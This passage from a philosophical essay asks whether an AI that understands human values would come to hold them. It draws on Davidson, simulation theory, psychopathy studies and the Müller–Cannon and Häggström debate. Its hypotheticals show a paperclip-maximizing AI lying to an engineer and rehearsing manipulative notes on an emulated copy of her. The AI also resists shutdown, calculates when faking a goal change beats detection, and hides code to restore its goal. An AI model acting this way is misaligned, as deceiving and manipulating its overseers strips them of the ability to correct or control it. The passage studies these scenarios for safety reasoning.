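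Shapelessness is also open to doubt. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that its defenders must accept a radical form of particularism, roughly the view that morality has no general principles because a feature's moral significance depends on the rest of the case. Kirchin agrees with McDowell that thick concepts can't be split into a description and an attitude, but he thinks the argument from shapelessness doesn't quite establish this.

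He also mentions the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that shapelessness may extend beyond evaluative concepts to any concept that applies to a thing because of its other features. "Chair" may be an example, since no list of shapes and materials seems to cover every chair. A machine could presumably learn from examples to recognize new chairs without wanting to sit in one. If "cruel" is shapeless in the same way, its shapelessness doesn't show that recognizing cruelty requires caring about it.

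The machine doesn't need perfect mastery of the concept either. McDowell's argument is about applying "cruel" correctly in any number of new cases, but the machine only has to forecast what one woman will do about one order. If the forecast has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, the machine can keep a second power supply ready.

The argument still gives the critic some support. According to Kirchin, the anthropologist can make sense of the strange taboo because she already has related concepts, such as blame and limits, and a general interest in treating some acts as completely unacceptable. A mind that had never cared about anything except paperclips might have nothing comparable to draw on. This is a reason to think that understanding people takes some capacity for evaluation. But the anthropologist keeps her own values, so her case doesn't show that understanding a community leads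 anyone to adopt its values.

### Finding people largely right

Davidson's argument in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) is more ambitious, because it makes a degree of agreement a condition of understanding anybody at all. It starts from the fact that an action doesn't reveal a person's beliefs and desires separately. In his example, a climber wants to see into the next valley. He can climb an easy mountain, which may have the view, or a harder one, which certainly does. He values the harder climb exactly halfway between an easy climb with the view and an easy climb without it. If he takes the easy mountain, we can infer that he thinks it more likely than not to have the view, but only because we already know how much he values each outcome. The same difficulty arises with the engineer's switch, which she might press because she cares moderately about what she thinks is a serious danger or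 intensely about what she thinks is a slight one.

What people say doesn't settle the matter, because we have to interpret their words too. Davidson argues that an interpreter has to work out what a person means, believes and wants together, because the evidence about each depends on assumptions about the others. She can judge whether a combination makes sense only by her own standards, so she must find the other person mostly consistent, mostly right about plain facts, and in broad agreement with her about what is worth wanting. Davidson calls this the *principle of charity*. He thinks we have no other way to understand people, and he concludes that any creature that thinks and speaks must share our main values.

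Davidson objects that decision theories assume we know which options a person is choosing between. If he is right, the choice formula leaves out the hard part, which is working out what the person thinks her options are. If the engineer mistakes the red handle for the light switch, the machine has calculated the probability that she will choose to pull the red handle, but she thinks she is choosing whether to use the light switch.

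A critic of the paperclip story could use this argument to claim that a machine must interpret people correctly to outwit them, and must share their main values to interpret them correctly. A machine that understood us would then already be partly on our side. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (2020) discusses how Myers later extended Davidson's work and concluded that we share objective values.

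How much this helps the critic depends on how much agreement interpretation requires. Davidson asks only for "enough to give point to our differences", and he allows that people's preferences can perhaps depart further from what an interpreter finds rational than their beliefs can. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, note that charity sometimes requires us to ascribe to a speaker beliefs very different from our own, since the aim is to understand the speaker as well as possible.

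The machine may also agree with the engineer without sharing her values. Davidson's interpreter starts from evidence about which sentences a person would prefer to be true. The engineer would prefer that the warehouse not burn down, the power stay on and the forklift's brakes work. So would the machine, because fires, power cuts and accidents interrupt production. Thousands of agreements like these might establish what she means by "fire" and "danger", yet the machine would have reached every one by considering only how to make paperclips.

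Davidson would want more than this, because he includes views about "what is valuable in itself" among the central values an interpreter relies on. But his argument doesn't clearly support that stronger conclusion. Evidence about what someone would prefer to be true doesn't show whether she wants it for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The paperclip story is a counterexample to the idea that we must share whatever goals we understand. Its readers understand the machine well enough to predict that it will buy steel and resist being switched off, without coming to value paperclips themselves. Davidson could reply that they share much else with it, such as logic and beliefs about steel. That is true, but then interpretation requires a large overlap without requiring any particular value to be in it, and the critic needs it to include concern for human life. Kirchin mentions Sreenivasan's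 related objection to Davidson, that an anthropologist can understand a community's ethical judgements without accepting them. Kirchin agrees about the anthropologist but thinks Sreenivasan is too hard on Davidson.

It also isn't clear that Davidson would count the machine as an interpreter. The introduction to his book quotes his view that ends may be "represented in the system" without the system having them. On that view, a machine could store everything the engineer wants without wanting or understanding anything itself. The principle of charity then wouldn't apply to the machine, but it might still predict her very well.

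Davidson even describes a way to do part of this. It comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who showed how to work out the strength of a rational person's beliefs and desires from her simple preferences between options. The method still requires interpretation, because it assumes that she is consistent and that we know what her options are. But once we know enough of her preferences, we can predict the rest without having any of our own.

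### Simulating a desire and having it

Simulation theorists think we rarely calculate in this way. To predict whether a colleague will be angry when somebody interrupts her speech, we imagine being interrupted and notice how we would react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes the theory as the claim that people use their own minds to simulate the causes of other people's behaviour, typically by making decisions in a pretend context. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern version in separate papers in 1986. Alvin Goldman, who developed it further, contrasted process-driven prediction with theory-driven prediction. We can simulate a decision without knowing how decisions come about, because we can let our own minds produce it.

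This gives the critic an argument with three premises. First, the best way to predict people is to imagine being in their situation and see what one would decide. Second, this method works only if the predictor's mind responds to situations much as theirs do. Third, a mind that responds as theirs do wants much of what they want. The critic concludes that a machine that predicted people well would share many of their desires.

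Simulation theory describes how people predict one another, so it doesn't show that a machine must do it the same way. People may well use their own minds to simulate others because that is easier than building a theory. A machine without a human mind would have to use another method, just as meteorologists predict storms without creating them.

Researchers still disagree about whether people rely on simulation. The rival view, called the "theory" theory, is that we predict one another's behavior using a theory of how minds work, perhaps without being aware of it. *Folk Psychology* (2011) defends that view, arguing that none of Gordon's and Goldman's arguments is convincing and that the evidence makes simulation very implausible. If this view is right, even humans can predict the effects of a desire without sharing it.

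Even if simulation theory is right and the machine simulates us too, the argument fails at its last premise, because simulating a desire is different from having it. When we predict that a thirsty hiker will turn back to the stream, we may imagine being thirsty and deciding to turn back, but we don't get up for a glass of water. The imagined thirst affects only the imagined decision. In the same way, a simulated value affects only the choices that the simulator attributes to someone else.

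A simulator also has to know which preferences to pretend to have. Davidson finds the question "What would I prefer if I were you?" unintelligible, because the answer could be either what I now prefer or what you now prefer. If the paperclip machine imagines being in the engineer's position but keeps its own goal, it will predict that she orders more steel. To predict her choice correctly, it has to replace its goal with hers during the simulation, so it must already have a good idea of what she wants.

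### A novelist, a chess player and an emulated engineer

A novelist writing about a murderer has to decide what he does when a neighbour rings the bell ten minutes after the killing. She may imagine his panic so vividly that she knows he will wash the knife and forget the towel. She can do this without coming to want anyone dead, even though his wish to kill shapes what she writes about him.

However, the novelist probably knows panic, jealousy and shame from her own life, and she may use them to imagine his. Her example shows that someone can follow another person's reasoning to the end without adopting the goal behind it, but not that a mind with no human feelings could do the same.

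A chess player can predict her opponent's moves without sharing his goal. White predicts Black's reply by looking for the move that is best for Black. A simple chess program playing White scores positions from White's side and assumes that Black will choose the lowest score available. Suppose one move lets Black choose between positions worth +5 and −2, and another lets Black choose between positions worth +1 and +2. The program scores the first move as −2 and the second as +1, so it plays the second. It correctly works out which replies best serve Black's goal, and uses that to choose a move that works against it.

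The critic can fairly object that chess is too easy an example, because both players' goals are in the rule book and Black's is the opposite of White's. To predict the engineer, the machine has to infer a goal that nobody has written down.

Suppose a machine could emulate the engineer's whole mind. It could start a copy of her in a simulated factory, show the copy a draft of the note about the steel, and record whether she reaches for the switch. Then it could reset the copy and try another draft. After a thousand drafts, it could send the real engineer the one that worked best.

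If an emulation can care about anything, the emulated engineer cares about her colleagues exactly as much as the original does, and in every run her concern decides what she does. But it doesn't decide whether the machine orders the steel, which depends only on the number of paperclips. Even if the system as a whole contains somebody who holds human values, those values carry no weight in what the machine does.

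The copy's values could still interfere with the plan. If she worked out what was going on, she might pretend to be reassured by a note that would alarm the real engineer, and the machine would send that note. To prevent this, the machine would have to reset her before she became suspicious. So it can understand the engineer as well as she understands herself and keep its narrow goal, as long as it keeps the copy away from its controls. Nobody can build such a machine today, but a critic who says this combination is impossible has to explain what would go wrong if somebody built one.

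### What new cases might require

None of the three arguments shows that understanding a value leads to holding it. But together they make plausible the weaker claim that a system may need dispositions like ours to predict us in really new situations.

Suppose the machine considers reading out its safety notices in the voice of a technician who died last year and whom everyone on the night shift liked. Nothing in the log resembles this. Most people can tell at once that the engineer might find it horrible. They can also imagine her finding it touching, for example if the technician had recorded the notices himself before he died. They can tell because they react to the idea themselves. A machine without such reactions would need a theory detailed enough to replace them, covering grief, respect, consent and whatever else makes the difference.

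An AI might acquire a theory of what people value from a large enough record of human life. But the better the theory became, the more of our reactions it would have to reproduce, including reactions to situations nobody had foreseen. At some point it would be hard to distinguish a component that responded to every situation as a grieving colleague would from one that had a grieving colleague's dispositions. The critic may therefore be right that an excellent predictor of people would contain something like human feeling.

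The third premise depends on whether these dispositions stay in the part of the system that makes predictions. In the chess program and the machine with the emulated engineer, they stay there by design. Other designs might use the same machinery for prediction and choice, and then an imagined reaction could affect what the system itself does. Something like this may happen when a novelist can't bring herself to write a scene, though research on psychopathy and bullying suggests that people don't always react this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether it happens in trained AI systems, because nobody designs their inner workings part by part.

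Even if some human feeling did enter into the machine's own choices, it might be too weak to change them. Suppose the reassuring note about the steel is a lie, and simulating the engineer has left the machine with a slight aversion to deceiving her. The third premise is then true of this machine. But the machine expects 390,000 more paperclips if it lies, so it would tell her the truth only if its aversion outweighed that gain.

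## People who understand others and do not care

Psychologists can test the third premise in people because they can measure how well someone understands others separately from how much that person cares about them. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding what other people think and feel, and *affective empathy* is sharing some of those feelings. If the night engineer is frightened, a colleague with cognitive empathy can tell, and one with affective empathy is upset by it.

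Cognitive empathy is a way of modelling people. Affective empathy is one of the main ways other people's troubles come to affect what we do, though it isn't quite the same as holding a value. A nurse may look after a patient well without sharing his pain, and a visitor who shares it may leave the room to escape it. If understanding people's values always led to holding them, nobody could have good cognitive empathy and no concern for others.

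### What psychopathic offenders know about right and wrong

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, manipulativeness and poor impulse control. In prisons and forensic hospitals, clinicians usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which they score from interviews and records. The checklist includes callousness and lack of remorse, so a high score is evidence that someone cares little about others, but it doesn't show how well that person understands them.

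*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders in the Netherlands with 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. The men read 21 dilemmas about harming somebody for a benefit, usually to save other people. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The others involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm and didn't differ significantly from one another (p = 0.81). They also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal.

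The title claims more than the experiment showed, because Cima and colleagues didn't test whether the men cared about right and wrong. They inferred from the psychopathic men's crimes and diagnosis that those men didn't care. The psychopathic men's levels of the stress hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly in a stress test, but that test measured their reaction to pressure on themselves. With only 14 psychopathic men, the study could easily have missed a real difference in judgement. In 4 of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person for the sake of others, the psychopathic group was 20 to 40 per cent more accepting of the harm.

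Each dilemma also ended with "Would you do it?", a question about what a man would do rather than what he thinks is right, and the two can differ. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, studied 102 French students and found that those with more psychopathic traits differed from those with fewer in what they said they would choose, but not in what they judged acceptable. We would expect this if people can know a moral standard and give it little weight.

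Earlier experiments had suggested that psychopaths lack some moral knowledge. Most people distinguish *moral* rules, such as the rule against hitting a waiter, from *conventional* rules, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Adult psychopaths typically judged both kinds of act equally forbidden. But a prisoner who wants to make a good impression may call everything seriously wrong. To make this strategy harder, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, told 109 offenders that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category, then asked them to sort the acts. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how accurately he sorted them.

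The philosopher Neil Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each category made the task easier. He points out that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the answers, and that offenders with higher scores on the emotional part of the checklist did worse. In his view, intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use moral language, and a lack of feeling matters when those patterns fail. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't help the critic of the paperclip story much, because a machine without feelings could also pick up such patterns. It might then be able to predict what the night engineer will call wrong in all but the strangest cases.

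Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) pooled 27 samples, containing 4,376 people, in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two measures therefore shared about 2 per cent of their variance (0.14 squared). Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, though this difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06). Individual results varied widely. For example, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found a correlation of 0.33 among 48 prisoners, while the correlation in Cima's study was 0.02.

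Even the 0.14 may overstate how much psychopaths fail to understand. More than half the comparisons used dilemmas like the trolley problem, and Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as unusual judgement. Some moral philosophers think that sacrifice is right, and people can also choose it for different reasons. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, experiments that separate these reasons have repeatedly found people with high psychopathy scores less sensitive to moral norms. In some samples they were less sensitive to consequences too. A psychopathic man who would push a stranger off a footbridge to save five people may mind the pushing less than others would, without caring more about the five.

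Psychopathy is more clearly related to what people say matters to them. In a smaller second analysis, Marshall and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between psychopathy and concern about harm. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, had found that the more psychopathic of 222 male offenders tended to care less about harm and fairness. *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions* (2018) reports that, among 121 students and 205 local residents, more psychopathic people were less concerned about harm and justice but showed no deficit in moral judgement. This study probably isn't independent support, because Marshall and colleagues seem to have included most of the same people.

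### How well they read minds

Judging trolley cases is only a small part of understanding people. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, boys with autism and other boys on how well they understood others and how much they cared about them. The boys with psychopathic tendencies were about as good as the comparison group at working out what others were thinking, but they reported less empathy for victims of aggression and cared less about the consequences of their own aggression. The autistic boys had more difficulty working out what others thought, but their empathy for victims was similar to the comparison group's. In this study, then, boys could be weak in either understanding or caring without being weak in both. However, the groups were small, with 21 boys with psychopathic tendencies and 23 comparison boys on the tasks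 that tested understanding of others' thoughts, and some boys may have pretended not to care.

Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out other people's thoughts, intentions and feelings. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly worse at it, with a correlation of −0.126 (confidence interval −0.168 to −0.083). The correlation was −0.170 in community samples and −0.107 in samples from prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, where it wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of sample wasn't significant either.

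This meta-analysis partly supports the critic. Song and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 388 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. The typical study had about a 22 per cent chance, so small studies that find no deficit are weak evidence that there is none.

But the tendency is slight, so many people can have both psychopathic traits and good mindreading. If both traits follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.126 means that about 46 per cent of people in the more psychopathic half of the population read minds better than average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation. Most people in that half aren't psychopaths, so this calculation doesn't show how common skilled mindreaders are among the most callous people.

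Some psychopathic people may also specifically fail to understand that being afraid is bad in itself. That could explain a result in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015), a study of 40 people from the community. High and low scorers on psychopathy gave similar judgements about physically hurting someone to achieve a goal, but high scorers, unlike low scorers, judged threatening someone with injury no differently from harmless acts.

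If that explanation is right, lacking a feeling can make it harder to understand people who have it. A machine with the same difficulty might threaten the night engineer without foreseeing her reaction. It could still learn from experience that people who receive threats tend to reach for the switch.

The critic may say that this sort of learning isn't real understanding. Marshall and colleagues quote a remark from 1962 that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music". Criminal law in many places makes a similar distinction. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* explains that a defendant may know that society forbids an act without appreciating its moral significance. The paper proposes studying this appreciation through people's implicit moral attitudes.

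If appreciating a value includes being moved by it, anyone who appreciates a value must hold it to some degree, and the third premise is true by definition. But this makes the second premise much harder to defend, because the evidence about psychopaths suggests that someone can predict a good deal about people without being moved by what matters to them.

### Ability and habit

People don't always use the understanding they have. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested 106 male prisoners with pictures of a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. If two dots are in front of the figure and one is behind it, the prisoner sees three dots, but the figure could see only two. People asked how many dots they see themselves usually answer more slowly if the figure's view is different, as if they had taken its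 perspective without meaning to.

The more psychopathic prisoners showed less of this slowing. But when they were asked to say how many dots the figure could see, they were no worse than other prisoners at setting their own view aside. They could take another perspective when the task required it, but did so less automatically. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, describes this pattern as taking other people's perspectives when it helps to achieve a goal and ignoring them otherwise. This might spare psychopathic people the emotional consequences of what they do to others.

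Researchers disagree about what the dot task measures. The figure faces one wall, so it may draw attention to that wall as an arrow would, without participants thinking about what the figure sees. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* says the dispute is unresolved, but also reports that weaker automatic perspective-taking was associated with callous and criminal behaviour outside the laboratory.

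In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched videos of hands touching, some affectionately and some painfully. When simply watching, the offenders showed less activity than the other men in brain areas involved in empathy. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* notes that this difference shrank when the researchers told the men to empathize with the people in the videos.

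In another brain-imaging study, Decety and colleagues (2013) asked people to look at pictures of bodily injuries and imagine that the pain was their own or somebody else's. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, psychopathic participants' empathy circuits responded when they imagined their own pain but not when they imagined another person's. It isn't clear why this study found a much larger deficit during deliberate imagining than Meffert's did. The tasks differed, and imagining that somebody is in pain may not be the same as trying to feel it with them.

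The critic could use these results to make a better argument. Perhaps psychopaths don't care about other people because they seldom keep others' points of view in mind, and anyone who always did so would be moved by them. A paperclip machine that had to watch its operators constantly would have to keep track of what they thought, so it would lack the inattention that keeps psychopaths from caring.

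This argument has two problems. Brain activity during a video isn't concern, and neither experiment tested whether men who deliberately took another perspective became kinder. The argument also assumes that attention produces concern, but most people may pay attention because they already care. A mother listens for her baby's cry because she cares about him. A machine could attend to the engineer constantly because her decisions affect the number of paperclips, much as a swindler listens closely to a widow because he wants her savings. To support the argument, researchers would have to show that prolonged attention leads callous people to act against their own interests for someone else's sake.

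### Bullies, schemers and helpful children

People without a diagnosis can also use their understanding of others unkindly. In *Social cognition and bullying*, Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) used short stories to test how well 193 children aged seven to ten understood what characters thought and felt. The ringleaders among the bullies scored higher than their followers, the victims and the victims' defenders. A ringleader may need this skill to predict which nickname will hurt most and who will laugh at it.

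Most bullies may not be so perceptive, however. Shakoor and colleagues (2012), in *A prospective longitudinal study of children's theory of mind and adolescent involvement in bullying*, followed 2,232 British children. Those who were worse at working out what others were thinking at five were more likely to be involved in bullying at twelve, whether as bullies or as victims. The study didn't look at ringleaders separately, so both results may be right.

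Paal and Bereczkei (2007), in *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism*, found no significant relationship between mindreading ability and Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others coldly for one's own benefit. Better mindreaders should be less Machiavellian if understanding people made us care about them, and more Machiavellian if manipulation depended on exceptional insight.

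Côté and colleagues (2011) offer one explanation of such mixed results in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*. They measured people's knowledge of how to manage emotions, such as what to do to calm down or cheer up. In their first study, people who cared about being moral gave more to others in a group game, especially if they knew more about managing emotions. In the second, Machiavellian people behaved worse toward others at work, again especially if they had more of this knowledge. The same knowledge seems to have helped people do more of what they already wanted to do. The studies can't show this for certain, because they measured existing differences in knowledge rather than teaching it to anyone.

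The best evidence for the critic comes from children. In *Theory of Mind and Prosocial Behavior in Childhood*, Imuta and colleagues (2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to twelve. Children who were better at mindreading were also more likely to help, comfort and cooperate, with a correlation of 0.19. If we assume a bell curve as before, about 56 per cent of the children in the top half for mindreading would be more helpful than average.

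One reason may be that understanding others leads children to care about them. But children may also learn more about people because they care, or good language skills and attentive parents may encourage both understanding and caring. A child who already wants to help will also help better if she can tell who is upset and why.

Under this last explanation, there can be a positive correlation even if understanding never makes anyone care more. Suppose that in a group of 100 children, 80 like to see their classmates happy and 20 enjoy upsetting them. If better mindreading leads each of the 80 to do two more kind things a week and each of the 20 to do two fewer, the group does 120 more kind things a week, although every child wants the same things as before. If the numbers were reversed, the same improvement in mindreading would make the group less kind.

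### What carries over to a machine

The third premise is only that whoever understands people's values comes to hold them "to some degree", and no questionnaire can show that a psychopath's concern for others is exactly zero. But a bully who chooses a nickname because it will hurt understands that his victim doesn't want to be humiliated, and treats this as a reason to do it. This couldn't happen if understanding always brought concern that affects a person's choices. A critic can keep the third premise by insisting that the bully still cares a little, but that concern didn't change what he did. If concern can be this weak, the fourth premise, that a machine's concern for people would override its narrow goal, is much less plausible.

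The bully is therefore a counterexample to the claim that understanding must lead to concern in every mind, human or artificial. But the evidence about people doesn't show that a narrow goal would survive such understanding. Psychopathic offenders want many things and often act on impulse, and none of these studies followed anyone who put a single goal above everything else for years.

Imuta's correlation shows what usually happens in children, and it is harder to apply to machines. Humans evolved to live in groups and care for their young, and most of the children in those studies probably had some interest in other people's welfare before they could understand a story about a false belief. If mindreading makes children kinder by helping them act on that interest, it wouldn't make a machine kinder unless the machine already had a similar interest.

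Lacking such an interest wouldn't make the machine a psychopath either. A psychopath has human appetites, and part of his trouble is that he pays little attention to other people when he has nothing to gain from them. A machine might pay close attention to everyone and have no appetites. We could expect it to become kinder as it understands us better only if we had reason to think its design or training had given it a motive that better understanding could serve.

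## Whether an agent that can question its goal would change it

The critic's fourth premise is that an agent that holds people's values will let those values override its narrow goal. This mostly relies on the machine questioning its goal and giving it up, as people sometimes do. A man who has collected stamps for ten years may wonder why he does it and sell his albums. To do the same, a paperclip maximizer would need some standard by which paperclips fall short, and much of the dispute is about where that standard would come from.

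### Stepping outside the task

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk from AI with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In their view, a machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, but only instrumental intelligence is compatible with any goal. They argue that the conclusion therefore doesn't follow, because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

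Müller and Cannon think escape takes general intelligence because a program that can only play chess, however well, has no information about anything beyond the board. They discuss the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's scenario of a machine whose goal is to maximize its chess performance. It works out that more computing power, electricity and its own survival would all help. It might then study its opponents' psychology and decide that killing everybody is the safest way to win. To become dangerous, the machine has to consider things outside what Müller and Cannon call the *frame* of chess moves, the range of things that count as relevant to the task.

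They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier has a fixed problem, which is how best to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. She may decide to lose the battle to win the war. A machine that could defeat humanity would need to think like the general. However, the general in this example never asks whether the war is worth winning. She revises her instrumental goals to serve a fixed final goal, which a paperclip maximizer could do too.

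Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. Believers in the standard argument suppose that four of these are open to it:

- It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose.
- "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off."
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances of achieving its goals.
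- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

The agent is supposed to be unable to think the other ten thoughts. These include that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that the agent is responsible for its actions, that stabbing a person hurts her and should therefore be avoided, and that "some goals are better than others".

Müller and Cannon find the line between the two lists arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can realize that electricity is relevant to Go would not also realize that it should reflect on its goals. They accept that there may be kinds of intelligence between the strictly instrumental and the fully reflective, but doubt that any of these is broad enough to threaten humanity and still too narrow for ethics. They also admit that they could be wrong, and that a purely instrumental AI could do great damage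 if people designed or used it badly.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

Müller and Cannon mention four ways an intelligent agent might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the result. They reply that people sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly. This shows that some minds can do this, but not that every intelligent mind would.

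*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) goes through the four possibilities. Häggström rules out inability, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can. He also rules out revising a goal without acting on the new one, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to bring about. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, which may depend on its design. He argues that even a machine that did reflect would rarely or never revise its goal, except in special situations such as a threat.

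He answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to an agent. The agent may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider everything on both lists, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the ten thoughts supposedly closed to the Go machine is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If utility means games won, and the number of games won stays the same, this thought is false, so a machine that reasons well will reject it.

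The thought could be true if its meaning didn't depend on the machine's goal, for example if it meant that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. Häggström expects the machine to agree and carry on anyway, since its goal is to win at Go.

On this account, the line between the lists isn't arbitrary. The machine would even accept several of the thoughts it supposedly can't have. It knows that stabbing people hurts them, because it needs such facts to predict their behavior. It would also agree that some goals are better than others, since an agent that wants to win at Go will win more games than one that wants to lose. It rejects only the conclusion that it should avoid stabbing people even when avoiding it wouldn't hinder its goal.

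Müller and Cannon could object that Häggström has chosen a meaning of "better" by which the machine's goal will almost always rank best. The stamp collector who wonders whether his hobby was worth ten years is asking whether stamps matter enough, not whether collecting stamps leads to more stamps. Häggström's Go machine never considers whether Go matters enough.

### Judging a goal by its own standard

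Häggström thinks a machine with a final goal would normally use that goal to judge any proposed replacement. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximizer to consider whether preserving forests would be a better goal, and it predicts these results:

| Choice | Paperclips made | Forests preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Change to preserving forests | 1,000 | 500 |

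Suppose a machine that values paperclips considers changing its goal to valuing forests. The change would be better for forests, but the machine still judges its options by paperclips. It expects a million if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it changes, so it keeps its goal. It has reflected on its goal without making a mistake. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, ask what you could say to such a machine if it were about to turn you into paperclips. You could point out an error in its mathematics, if it had made one. Otherwise you would have to show that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

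This is the reasoning behind goal preservation, and it has limits. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states it for an agent that cares only about maximizing its utility function and is intelligent enough to predict which actions would alter that function. An agent that can't predict this might change its goal by accident. The paperclip maximizer might read thousands of novels to understand the night engineer without foreseeing that they would alter what it wants. But a more intelligent machine would be better at foreseeing such accidents, so in this respect intelligence protects the narrow goal.

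The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine that makes paperclips couldn't rise above its narrow view, see that preserving ecosystems is more valuable, and switch to that goal. Häggström replied that such a machine's goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximize paperclips.

Häggström later admitted that this reply has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of the theory he was defending. The calculation shows that an agent will keep its goal if it continues to score its options by paperclips, but it can't show that the agent would still score them that way after long reflection. The reply also makes the theory hard to test, because any machine that gave up paperclips would count as never having had them as its final goal.

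Formal decision theory allows an agent to change its goal but doesn't give it a reason to. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend's remark that nothing in the theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities while keeping its probabilities fixed. A critic who expects the machine to switch from paperclips to forests still has to explain why it would. If the machine already cares about something besides paperclips, its goal wasn't so narrow. If it doesn't, the critic needs a standard that any mind could reach by reason alone, and whether one exists is a question about moral realism.

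### Threats and bargains

A paperclip maximizer can sometimes get more paperclips by giving up its goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximizer's code. This AI threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts its goal. If the maximizer does, the AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise. Obeying would leave more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

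In a gentler story from Miller and colleagues, programmers fear their paperclip machine and consider turning it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realize this. It therefore changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. Later it extends its concern to all of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everybody into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

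The programmers respond to the machine's goal, as far as they can see it, as well as to its behaviour, so the machine may not get the same benefit by acting kindly while keeping its old goal. Suppose a real change of goal leads to 400,000 paperclips, a successful pretence to 1,000,000 and a shutdown to none. If the programmers detect a pretence with probability *d* and then shut the machine down, pretending yields an average of 1,000,000 × (1 − *d*) paperclips, so the machine does better to change its goal when *d* is above 0.6.

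Understanding people could make the machine less kind, contrary to what the critic expects, because it might fool its programmers more easily. If this lowered *d* from 0.7 to 0.3, pretending to change its goal would be worth 700,000 paperclips instead of 300,000, and the machine would keep its goal. Miller and colleagues also consider a machine that really changes its goal but hides a virus near its code to change it back later.

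Miller and colleagues argue that a machine far more powerful than anyone else would have no need to make such bargains. But many equally matched machines fighting for survival might each replace nearly all of their original goals with ones that made them attractive allies. They conclude that intelligence and goals aren't independent in every environment, since a smarter machine will know more about which changes are worth making. They add that their analysis doesn't weaken the case for taking AI risk seriously.

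An agent that changes its goal as part of a bargain can also end up worse off by its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts both goals equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. Both agree to hate paperclips too, because under their new goals the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer could have prevented this by accepting only changes that were also good by its original goal.

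If a machine permanently changed its goal, people would be safer whatever its motive. But it would have changed because others had power over it, not because it had realized that paperclips are worthless.

### Goals that a machine has to learn

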